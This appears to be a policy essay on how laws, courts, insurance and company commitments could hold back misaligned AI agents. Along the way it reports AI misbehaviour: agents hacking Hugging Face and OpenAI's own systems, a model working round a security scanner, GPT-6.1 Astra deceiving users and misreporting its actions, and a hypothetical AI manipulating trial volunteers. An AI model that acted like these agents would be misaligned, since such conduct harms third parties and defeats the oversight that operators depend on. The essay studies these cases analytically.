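California has the most extensive formal rules on internal use. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months. The duty to publish information at release does not apply to internal use, because the law treats a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to someone else. The state also has no power to stop internal use, however worrying the summaries are. Newsom's November recommendations would go considerably further than the current law.

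Recital 97 of the EU AI Act excludes purely internal processes unless they are essential to providing a product or service to others, or affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that an agent which writes and tests the code for a product on sale is essential to that product. That is a reasonable reading, but a developer could reply that its engineers would have done the work without the agent, only more slowly. The developer could also rely on the Act's exemption for research.

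Officials are at least asking what happens inside the companies. In its first requests to developers, the Commission asked whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin's account of remarks by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. The answers will depend heavily on the developers' own records. Customers and journalists can examine a product on sale, but usually only a company's staff can know when it gives an agent new access to its training code. California's protection for employees who report catastrophic risks may therefore matter more here than its fines.

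### Chinese developers and Chinese rules

Chinese developers, often cited as the reason Western rules can't work, are subject to European law when they sell in Europe. But Western regulators can't control how those companies behave in China.

China requires developers to file their algorithms with the national internet regulator and their generative services with its provincial offices. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this a "dual filing" requirement in *Cybersecurity 2026*. No American law requires a developer to file anything before a chatbot goes on sale, so a Chinese company faces a stricter check before release than OpenAI does at home, though a largely political one. The Chinese requirement applies to services for the public in mainland China, so it doesn't cover a service offered only to foreigners.

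China's internet regulator and two ministries published guidelines for AI agents on 8 May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes this as the first time China had treated agents as a separate subject of governance. Under the guidelines, users must keep the final say over what an agent does and be able to see its actions. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves.

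This approach sorts agents by where people use them, which has merits because an agent does more damage in a hospital than in a photo-editing app. But a frontier agent works in almost any sector, and a very capable coding agent of doubtful alignment might count as low-risk because its customers write office software. The same guidelines set a target of 70% adoption of agents across major industries by 2027, so officials who slow down such an agent will be working against their own government's target.

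### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Two governments that distrust each other could still agree to hold back the same kinds of AI system from deployment. The American and Chinese governments discussed AI at two summits in autumn 2026, but so far they have agreed mainly to hold talks.

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, the seventh of which concerns AI. The two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published almost the same words, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In the published wording, neither government defined an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or promised to restrict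 any system.

An incident channel between two governments could still be useful. If an agent from one country broke into the other's computers, each government would want to know quickly whether it was facing a rogue program or a deliberate attack. The channel would limit the damage from a deployment that had already gone wrong, without requiring either government to stop deployments.

When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global AI regulation and Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Bessent announced a more specific understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".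 Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

Even if this understanding were firm, it would cover only a small part of the problem. Armies would have to keep a person involved in launching major operations, but a company in either country could still sell a misaligned agent to banks and power stations. In the same interview, Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Amodei also sees the lead over China as limiting how far American companies can slow down.

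Abiri thinks this reasoning, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", defeats itself. It holds that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He notes that the gap in measured performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and asks why anyone would give up lasting safety for a lead that disappears so quickly. This is a good argument against racing. But if capabilities spread within months, a country that holds back alone can also expect a rival to deploy something similar within months. Fast diffusion makes an agreement between the two countries more valuable, but it doesn't make either more willing to hold back first.

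### Chips as a means of enforcement

A frontier AI project is harder to move out of a jurisdiction than a website. Training needs many thousands of advanced chips in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. The American company Nvidia designs most of those chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. A government with influence over the chip supply can affect developers who ignore its other laws.

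On 16 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against evading chip controls through data centres in third countries. Tang reports that overseas data centres serving companies from countries including China and Russia must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences because the government sees a higher risk of diversion there.

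The government wrote these rules to preserve a lead over China, and they apply equally to aligned and misaligned systems. But officials could use the same controls for safety, for example by forbidding data centres to serve a developer that had ignored an order to withdraw a model. Data centres that knew their customers' names could comply more easily, but they would not know which models those customers were running, so inspectors would also need some way to check the computations.

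Chip controls also limit training much more than use. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of chip memory, just enough to run a copy. The H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies may buy under licence. Cutting off the supply could delay the next frontier model by many months, but would do little to stop people from running a model whose weights were already in circulation.

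This leverage may not last either. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind. Each time the rules tighten, these companies have another reason to catch up.

The AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models, except some open ones, to appoint a representative in the EU, but a fine would do little to deter a developer with no assets or customers there. Large American companies have both, though they cooperated unevenly before the Commission's powers took effect. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* contrasts OpenAI's offer of access to its model with Anthropic's decision to decline a meeting with members of the European Parliament about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

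A developer's home government has much more control over its releases than a foreign regulator does. GovAI reports that American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Fable, which had been widely available, and the version of Mythos that it offered to selected organisations. It concludes that American security concerns may now limit Europeans' access to frontier AI more than regulation does. Congress could pass a law requiring American developers to have a licence wherever they sold their models. Refusing a licence would then prevent a release, whereas a European order would only move it elsewhere. The law would not bind Z.ai or other Chinese developers, one of which could, on current estimates, publish a model of similar ability about half a year later.

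## Liability for harm

Anyone injured by an AI agent can sue its developer, even if no legislature has passed a law about AI. Courts have dealt with careless conduct and dangerous products for well over a century. They can also hear cases about agents that the developer never sold, which most AI rules don't cover. But courts usually act after the harm, so liability prevents a release only if the developer expects it to cost more than waiting.

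### What a victim would have to prove

Suppose the log-deleting model goes on sale and a hospital uses it to tidy a database. The model erases some patients' allergy records, and a doctor gives one of those patients a drug that harms her. The kind of liability determines what she has to prove against the developer.

To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that reasonable care would have prevented her injury. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that this inquiry is narrow. If a driver hits someone, the court asks whether he was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would ask whether the developer ran the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understood. One good piece of evidence for the patient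 is that the developer had already seen the model delete logs.

Strict liability applies even to someone who took every reasonable precaution. American courts impose it for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and Weil wants them to treat frontier AI development the same way. The patient would then have to show only that the model caused her injury and that the injury came from the kind of danger that makes the activity abnormally dangerous.

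Product liability lies between the two. The seller of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the seller was, but the victim has to prove the defect. In design cases, many American courts ask whether the seller could have used a reasonable alternative, which is much of what they would ask in a negligence case. The patient might have to show that another way of training the model would have prevented the deletions, and perhaps nobody knows of one. Product liability also normally covers only things a company supplies to others, so it would rarely apply to an agent that breaks out of a laboratory test.

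A developer that takes every known precaution before releasing a model is unlikely to be found negligent, even if it still doubts that the model is aligned. Weil thinks this is the main gap in negligence law. Alignment is an unsolved problem, so even the best available precautions may be inadequate, and the responsible choice may be to wait. Only strict liability would make the developer liable for harm caused by releasing the model, however careful it had been.

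### A firm that cannot pay

Expected damages are part of p × L in the release inequality. Suppose a release is worth $5 billion to a firm and carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, twice the gain. If a court could collect the full trillion, the firm would wait. But a firm with $300 billion in assets can't pay more than that, so its expected payment is at most $3 billion. The firm therefore releases, with an expected net gain of at least $2 billion.

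The firm's expected payment is p multiplied by the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. Once the harm exceeds the assets, further harm doesn't increase the payment, so this firm would pay no more for a $10 trillion catastrophe than for a $300 billion one.

A firm is judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might award, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't fully deter it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such firms have too little reason to take care and too much reason to engage in risky activities. They also buy too little liability insurance, because part of each premium would pay for damages that they could otherwise escape through bankruptcy.

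He also found that a negligence rule can be better than strict liability at making such a firm take precautions. Suppose the firm in the example could cut the risk from 1% to 0.5% by spending $2 billion on better monitoring, and that a court would consider this reasonable care.

| In billions of dollars | Release as it is | Release with monitoring | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's gain after paying for monitoring | 5 | 3 | 0 |
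| Expected harm | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Firm's expected profit under strict liability | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Firm's expected profit under negligence | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Gain minus expected harm | −5 | −2 | 0 |

Under strict liability, monitoring reduces the firm's expected damages by only $1.5 billion, which is less than it costs. Under negligence, monitoring frees the firm from liability and saves it $3 billion, so the firm pays for it. But the firm then releases a model whose expected harm still exceeds the gain, and if the disaster happens, the firm owes the victims nothing. In the last row, holding back is the best option, but neither rule leads a firm this size to do so. Strict liability would if the firm could pay the full trillion dollars.

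### Does a trillion-dollar valuation help?

Some developers are now worth far more than $300 billion. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. On paper, that is enough to pay for a trillion-dollar disaster.

The victims could not count on the company's market value for compensation, because that value is what investors think its future profits are worth. A disaster on that scale would drive away customers and probably lead governments to shut the model down, so the shares would fall long before a court ruled. If they lost 80% of their value, at most about $350 billion would be left, and lenders might have a claim on the company before the victims did.

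The fall in the share price would still deter the owners, because they would bear the loss. If the disaster made the company worthless, they would lose the whole $1.75 trillion, whether or not any of it went to victims. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $17.5 billion, more than three times the gain from release. So a company as valuable as Anthropic ought to hold back in this example, and most of the deterrent would come from the fall in the share price rather than from court-ordered damages.

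This is some comfort, but a high valuation also raises the cost of waiting. The $17.5 billion expected loss is 1% of the company's value, and Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day. If news of a delay would lower the share price by more than 1%, the company would lose less by releasing. The result also depends on the company's own estimate of the risk. If it puts the risk at one in a thousand, the expected loss is $1.75 billion and the company releases. And since a company can't lose more than its entire value, liability gives it no more reason to avoid the permanent loss of human control than to avoid a $2 trillion disaster.

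### Charging for near misses

Weil's main proposal is to collect some of the money earlier through punitive damages, which courts sometimes award on top of compensation for the victim's loss. He would have courts award them when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe too large to insure.

In Weil's example, a drug company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But the case also shows that the company was using a system that would deceive people, and a shrewder system might have behaved well until it could gain more by misbehaving. Weil would make the company pay for taking that larger risk as well.

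The size of the extra award depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. If a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage and courts expect 1,000 near misses for each one, they could add $10 billion to every near-miss award, which the largest developers could pay. If courts expect only ten, they would have to add $1 trillion, and the firm would be judgment-proof again. Weil accepts this limit. He estimates that 1,000 near misses per catastrophe would let punitive damages cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but that ten would probably be too few to deter the most extreme risks.

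There were many warning shots in 2026. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) cites reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour. But most of these incidents had caused no known harm, and normally nobody can claim damages without harm. Minor incidents may also become rarer as models improve, as Carlsmith expected, while the major risk stays the same.

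American law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and have no practice of basing them on disasters that never happened. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court also held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Hugging Face has billed OpenAI $100 million for the July break-in, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Even if a court awarded the full amount as compensation, punitive damages of nine times that would be $900 million, far short of the $10 billion in the example.

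Developers might also respond by preventing the near misses without reducing the underlying danger, the kind of false fix that Carlsmith feared. A legislature could limit this by allowing the extra damages only when the precautions that would have prevented the small harm would also have made the large one less likely. Judges would then need a good understanding of what causes misalignment, which even developers currently lack.

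### Making developers insure

Compulsory insurance would raise the money before any harm occurred. A law could forbid developers to deploy a powerful model unless they had insurance covering a stated amount of damage. Weil suggests that regulators set the amount by estimating the most harm the model would be likely to cause.

Insurance has an advantage over other forms of liability because its price depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk, not the developer's. Suppose the developer sincerely puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand, but the insurer looks at the deleted logs and puts it at one in a hundred. Cover for $600 billion would then cost at least $6 billion, which is more than the release is worth, so the developer waits even though it still thinks the insurer is wrong. In this case, doubt about alignment stops the release without anyone having to prove that the model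 is dangerous.

Liability insurance would work only if insurers could judge the danger and cover the losses. They have no past AI catastrophes on which to base premiums, and would depend on tests that models may be learning to recognise. An insured developer may also become less careful, unless the insurer can monitor it and raise its premium.

In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). If insurance were compulsory and nobody would sell the required cover, the requirement would in effect ban deployment.

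In 1976, the American government wanted to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, but insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, who would not supply the vaccine without cover. Congress resolved this by making the federal government the defendant for injury claims. So a lack of insurance can delay a release, but a government that wants the product badly enough can remove the obstacle. A government that thought it was in an AI race with China might do the same.

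### Objections to relying on the courts

A victim has to show which system caused the harm, and how. A victim who can't identify the developer has nobody to sue, and in the summer of 2026 investigators could not establish whose agents had tried to enter a Canadian government website. Even when everyone knows the facts, some causal chains are too long for liability to reach. Weil gives the example of a company that releases an open model and frightens a rival into rushing out a careless product. If that product hurts people, they can't plausibly sue the first company, although it helped to cause the accident. Better records and rules about disclosing them would help victims identify the developer, but would not help in cases like Weil's.

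Other critics worry that heavy liability would deter useful releases. Weil replies that expected damages will hold a developer back only when they approach the benefits, which is when society should want caution. This is right if the developer collects most of the benefits through its prices. But a model that speeds up medical research may be worth far more to patients than to the company selling it. If the release in the earlier example brought $20 billion of benefits to the public as well as $5 billion to the firm, it would be worth the $10 billion of expected harm, but a firm liable for all the harm would still refuse to release it. Courts could also overestimate the risk, particularly when a jury has just heard about an accident.

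The hardest objection to answer is that there may be no courts left after a catastrophe. Near-miss damages and compulsory insurance are meant to address this by charging for the risk in advance. Neither works well against a system that does no visible harm until it can do a great deal, because there is no near miss to sue over and little for an insurer to notice. Weil says that if there were strong reasons to expect few smaller incidents that warn of a catastrophe, governments might need to approve models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs.

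He also says liability would do little to restrain a military project, because governments are largely immune from lawsuits and respond more to politics than to cost. Foreign developers with no local assets are another problem, which he says treaties between countries to enforce each other's judgments would only partly solve.

### A safe harbour for misuse

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, is more worried that courts will be unpredictable than that they will be weak. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed that government license private bodies to set standards for developers and certify those that meet them. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

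There are good arguments for the idea. A developer can't supervise millions of customers, and without it a jury in one state could set a standard for the whole industry after a single terrible crime. Private bodies could also revise their standards faster than a legislature. But developers might choose the most lenient certifier, so the scheme would depend heavily on the government's willingness to withdraw licences.

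The protection covers misuse by customers, so the developer can still be held liable when an agent does something nobody asked for. The safe harbour would protect the developer if a criminal used its model to write malware, but not in the case of the hospital's vanished records. Ball's proposal therefore keeps most of whatever deterrent liability offers against misaligned agents.

Courts would find it hard to distinguish a customer's misuse of an agent from the agent's own misbehavior. A customer might tell an agent to get a competitor's price list "by any means", and the agent might break into a server. The developer would call this misuse, the customer would say he had meant a web search, and the court would have to decide how far the break-in was due to the instruction and how far to the agent's own behavior. Developers would have a strong financial reason to describe every accident as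 misuse, and they would usually hold the records that could prove otherwise.

### The new European rules

The injured patient would have a better chance in the EU. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, even if it was not at fault. Under the directive, member states can no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items.

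The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

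Two features limit the directive's effect on agents whose alignment is in doubt. Only individuals can claim, and not for data they use professionally, so a company like Hugging Face could not use the directive after a break-in. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Member states may restrict this defence, but where it remains available, it could well protect the developer in the case behind the deployment premise, where a misaligned model had passed every test anyone knew how to run. The developer of the log-deleting model would find the defence harder to use, because its own staff had seen the deletions.

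In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help claimants whose cases depend on fault. It would have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that a developer's or user's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses harmed by an agent must therefore rely on the ordinary law of each member state, which usually requires them to prove fault and causation.

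### American proposals

In the United States, liability is mostly a matter of state law. Since 1 January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". This removes a defence that would have been particularly useful to the developer of a misaligned agent, but a victim must still prove their claim, including causation and, for negligence, a lack of care. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 would go further and make developers pay for some injuries to people who weren't using the model, even if the developer had been careful.

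Two federal bills proposed in the same year would have opposite effects on AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some suits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish certain technical information. A patient harmed by such an error might then be able to sue only her doctor.

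### Suits over chatbots

Families of young people who died by suicide brought the first prominent cases. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product for her claims about its design. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025.

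Florida brought a much broader case on 1 June 2026. It sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on ten counts that included negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In September a federal judge sent the case back to the state court where it began, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

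On 28 September, Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing its models. Walker and Lotz report that the request combined complaints about children's use of ChatGPT with the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents in which OpenAI's models had evaded restrictions. OpenAI replied that policy should apply to the whole industry, not to one company. No court is known to have granted the request by early December 2026. An injunction would stop a developer before the feared harm occurred, which damages can't do. But a judge may hesitate to halt an entire company's work over a consumer-protection case.

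### Suits over the agents

The plaintiff in the lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in is a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), rather than Hugging Face itself. LASST sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September 2026 (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of breaking the state's computer-crime law, partly by switching off its agents' cyber safeguards and giving them tasks they could not solve as intended. LASST wants an injunction that would force OpenAI to change how it develops agents.

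*Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on California's new statute to rule out the argument that the agents acted alone. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST must prove at least two difficult points. The first is that OpenAI acted knowingly, as the computer-crime law requires, and the company says it did not intend the attack. The second is that LASST itself was harmed. It argues that responding to the incident used its time and money, a much less direct injury than Hugging Face's.

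On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for misleading people about its testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. In one case, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords and keys. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory faces.

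Bonta wants an injunction, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation. The total penalty would depend far more on how the court counts violations than on the rate. If each loss of control were a violation, 80 of them would cost OpenAI $200,000, which it would barely notice. If the court instead counted each Californian who had read a misleading statement, two million readers would bring the penalty to $5 billion.

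Both California suits concern OpenAI's internal testing, which the main AI laws barely restrict. An injunction about how OpenAI isolates and monitors its agents could reduce the risk of unintentional deployment. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered Bonta's subpoena in September mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. A judge can order the company to produce more, so the suits may also bring out evidence.

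### What insurers cover

Many businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. In 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording much of the American insurance industry uses, introduced an optional exclusion for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". The insurer Berkley wrote what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion, according to the law firm Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026). Under such an exclusion, a business whose AI agent caused an accident would pay the damages itself.

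It is less clear how many policies contain these clauses. Big “I” Virtual University's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a prediction that 95% of insurers would adopt them at once. But Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that insurers were still weighing their options and that use of the exclusions might not be known until policies came up for renewal. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most clients had not checked their cover. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, quotes the head of the insurance broker Marsh as warning that broad exclusions could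 cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

Some insurers, including Munich Re and Armilla, instead sell policies specifically for AI risks. Jones Day notes that existing cyber or property policies may cover some losses, such as those from a failed logistics system.

Insurance exclusions could slow deployment a little by making customers nervous. A hospital without cover may decide against using an agent, or demand that the developer promise to pay for any damage. Anthropic has made some promises of this kind with no upper limit, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Such promises shift expected losses back to the company that decides on the release. They are of little use against a catastrophe, because the company can't pay more than its assets are worth. The exclusions also don't block a release as compulsory insurance would,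 since a developer that can't buy cover may release without it.

### Has liability held back a release?

No frontier developer is publicly known to have cancelled or delayed a model because it feared being sued. Anthropic gave other reasons for limiting Claude Mythos Preview, as did OpenAI for withdrawing GPT-6.1 Astra. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model if evaluations or monitoring show a need for more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to any of these decisions, but the public record would probably not show it because companies keep their lawyers' advice confidential.

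The clearest restriction to follow a set of lawsuits came in November 2025, when Character.AI, a consumer chatbot company, stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. By then it faced several lawsuits and questions from regulators, so liability was at most one of the reasons. The harm was also visible, and the families could name the company responsible. A court would have much less basis for acting against the developer of a frontier agent that has so far done nothing wrong.

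Large payments have not had an obvious effect on releases either. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full amount. It has since released several generations of more capable models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three months after Florida sued it.

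## Developers' own commitments to hold models back

OpenAI and Anthropic have both held models back under their own safety standards. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a capable agent that was nearly ready to sell, because it had scored badly on alignment tests. The deployment premise says that developers will sometimes fail to hold back in cases much like this one. No law required OpenAI to cancel the model or would have prevented its release.

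### How a promise restrains a company

A developer that makes a voluntary commitment publishes a standard, tests its models against it and gives someone the authority to decide whether a model passes. It faces consequences if people learn that it broke the commitment. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders, who are also responsible for its revenue, make the final decision to accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them.

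A firm that breaks a promise to hold a model back starts to lose trust and staff as soon as people notice, even if the model never does anything wrong. A promise can therefore restrain a firm that is overconfident about its model's safety, which liability seldom does.

The hypothetical firm from the first section, however, gains $5 billion by releasing at once and expects to lose $1 billion, so breaking its promise would have to cost more than $4 billion to change its decision. If the firm thinks outsiders have an even chance of noticing, the cost would have to exceed $8 billion.

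Outsiders are less likely to notice a broken promise if the promise is vague. Anyone can see whether a company sold a model it promised not to sell. But OpenAI promises not to deploy a highly capable model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and only people with access to the evidence can judge whether it has. A company can also rewrite an inconvenient promise, which usually does the company less harm than breaking it.

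### From testing to stopping, and part of the way back

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House they would test new models before release, with outside help, and publish what the models could do. They did not promise to withhold a model that failed the tests. That October, OpenAI (2023) described its progress on these commitments in an update for the Bletchley summit, along with its work on what became the Preparedness Framework.

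Anthropic had gone further in September 2023, when it promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a similar promise. They included Zhipu AI, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. Each would publish the thresholds at which it would consider a model's risk intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below them. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own models, and the agreement had no penalties.

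The companies later loosened these commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Google wrote that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic, which once had a clause like OpenAI's, dropped its unilateral promise to pause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

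Such clauses make more sense for misuse than for misalignment. If criminals can already get a model that writes good malware, a second one adds fairly little to the danger. But a rival's release does nothing to reduce the harm that a misaligned agent does itself. Suppose two companies each have a model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster by seeking power. If the two chances are independent, releasing both models raises the total risk from 5% to almost 10%, so the second company adds nearly as much risk as it would if it had no rival.

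### Training halts

OpenAI tightened its rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In its account of the break-in, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company says it was running the agents with reduced safeguards to test their full hacking ability, and that they also compromised parts of its own research systems.

OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks while it isolated its systems better, expanded its monitoring and raised its alignment standards. The pause applied to reinforcement learning for models OpenAI intended to deploy, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, but kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold. It restarted the main run on 28 August. That month it was also preparing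 a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Astra's capabilities, rather than the break-in, caused some of the slowdown. Axios reported on 7 August that OpenAI had expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Three days later, Axios suggested this might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Jackson also links to a Guardian report of 27 September that OpenAI had halted training of its latest models.

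OpenAI has also suspended a model's internal use because of how it behaved. In one incident, the model was working on long tasks and got around a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. It wrote, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get past the scanner. In response to this and similar incidents, OpenAI also built monitors that follow a whole sequence of actions.

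These halts matter because the main AI laws place few limits on training and internal use. A company can stop a run or cut off an agent the same day, without a court order. But the most serious halt came after an attack on another company, and OpenAI alone decided when its new safeguards were good enough for it to resume.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed the story that day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, cites reports that the model failed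 to tell people about actions it had or hadn't taken. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, describes the test results as failures on safety and alignment, including honesty.

Jain gave the public explanation, though under OpenAI's framework the company's leaders make the final decision. She described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. An agent gets little done if it stops to ask at every obstacle, but if it never asks, it may bypass restrictions it should respect. Customers pay for persistence, so the training that makes an agent more useful may also make it more likely to overstep. Carlsmith worried about this kind of system, which is attractive to deploy because its faults are so closely related to its strengths.

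Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra had a commercial cost for OpenAI. Developers had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at completing tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The news came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for developers. Jackson expected people to dismiss the cancellation as a stunt to excite investors. He doubted it was one, partly because investors were showing signs of reacting badly to talk about unsafe models.

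But OpenAI gave up only an upgrade and kept its main product. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, and OpenAI had launched two other GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before. A company whose best model was a year old would have had much more to lose, so the case is limited evidence of what a developer that had fallen behind would do.

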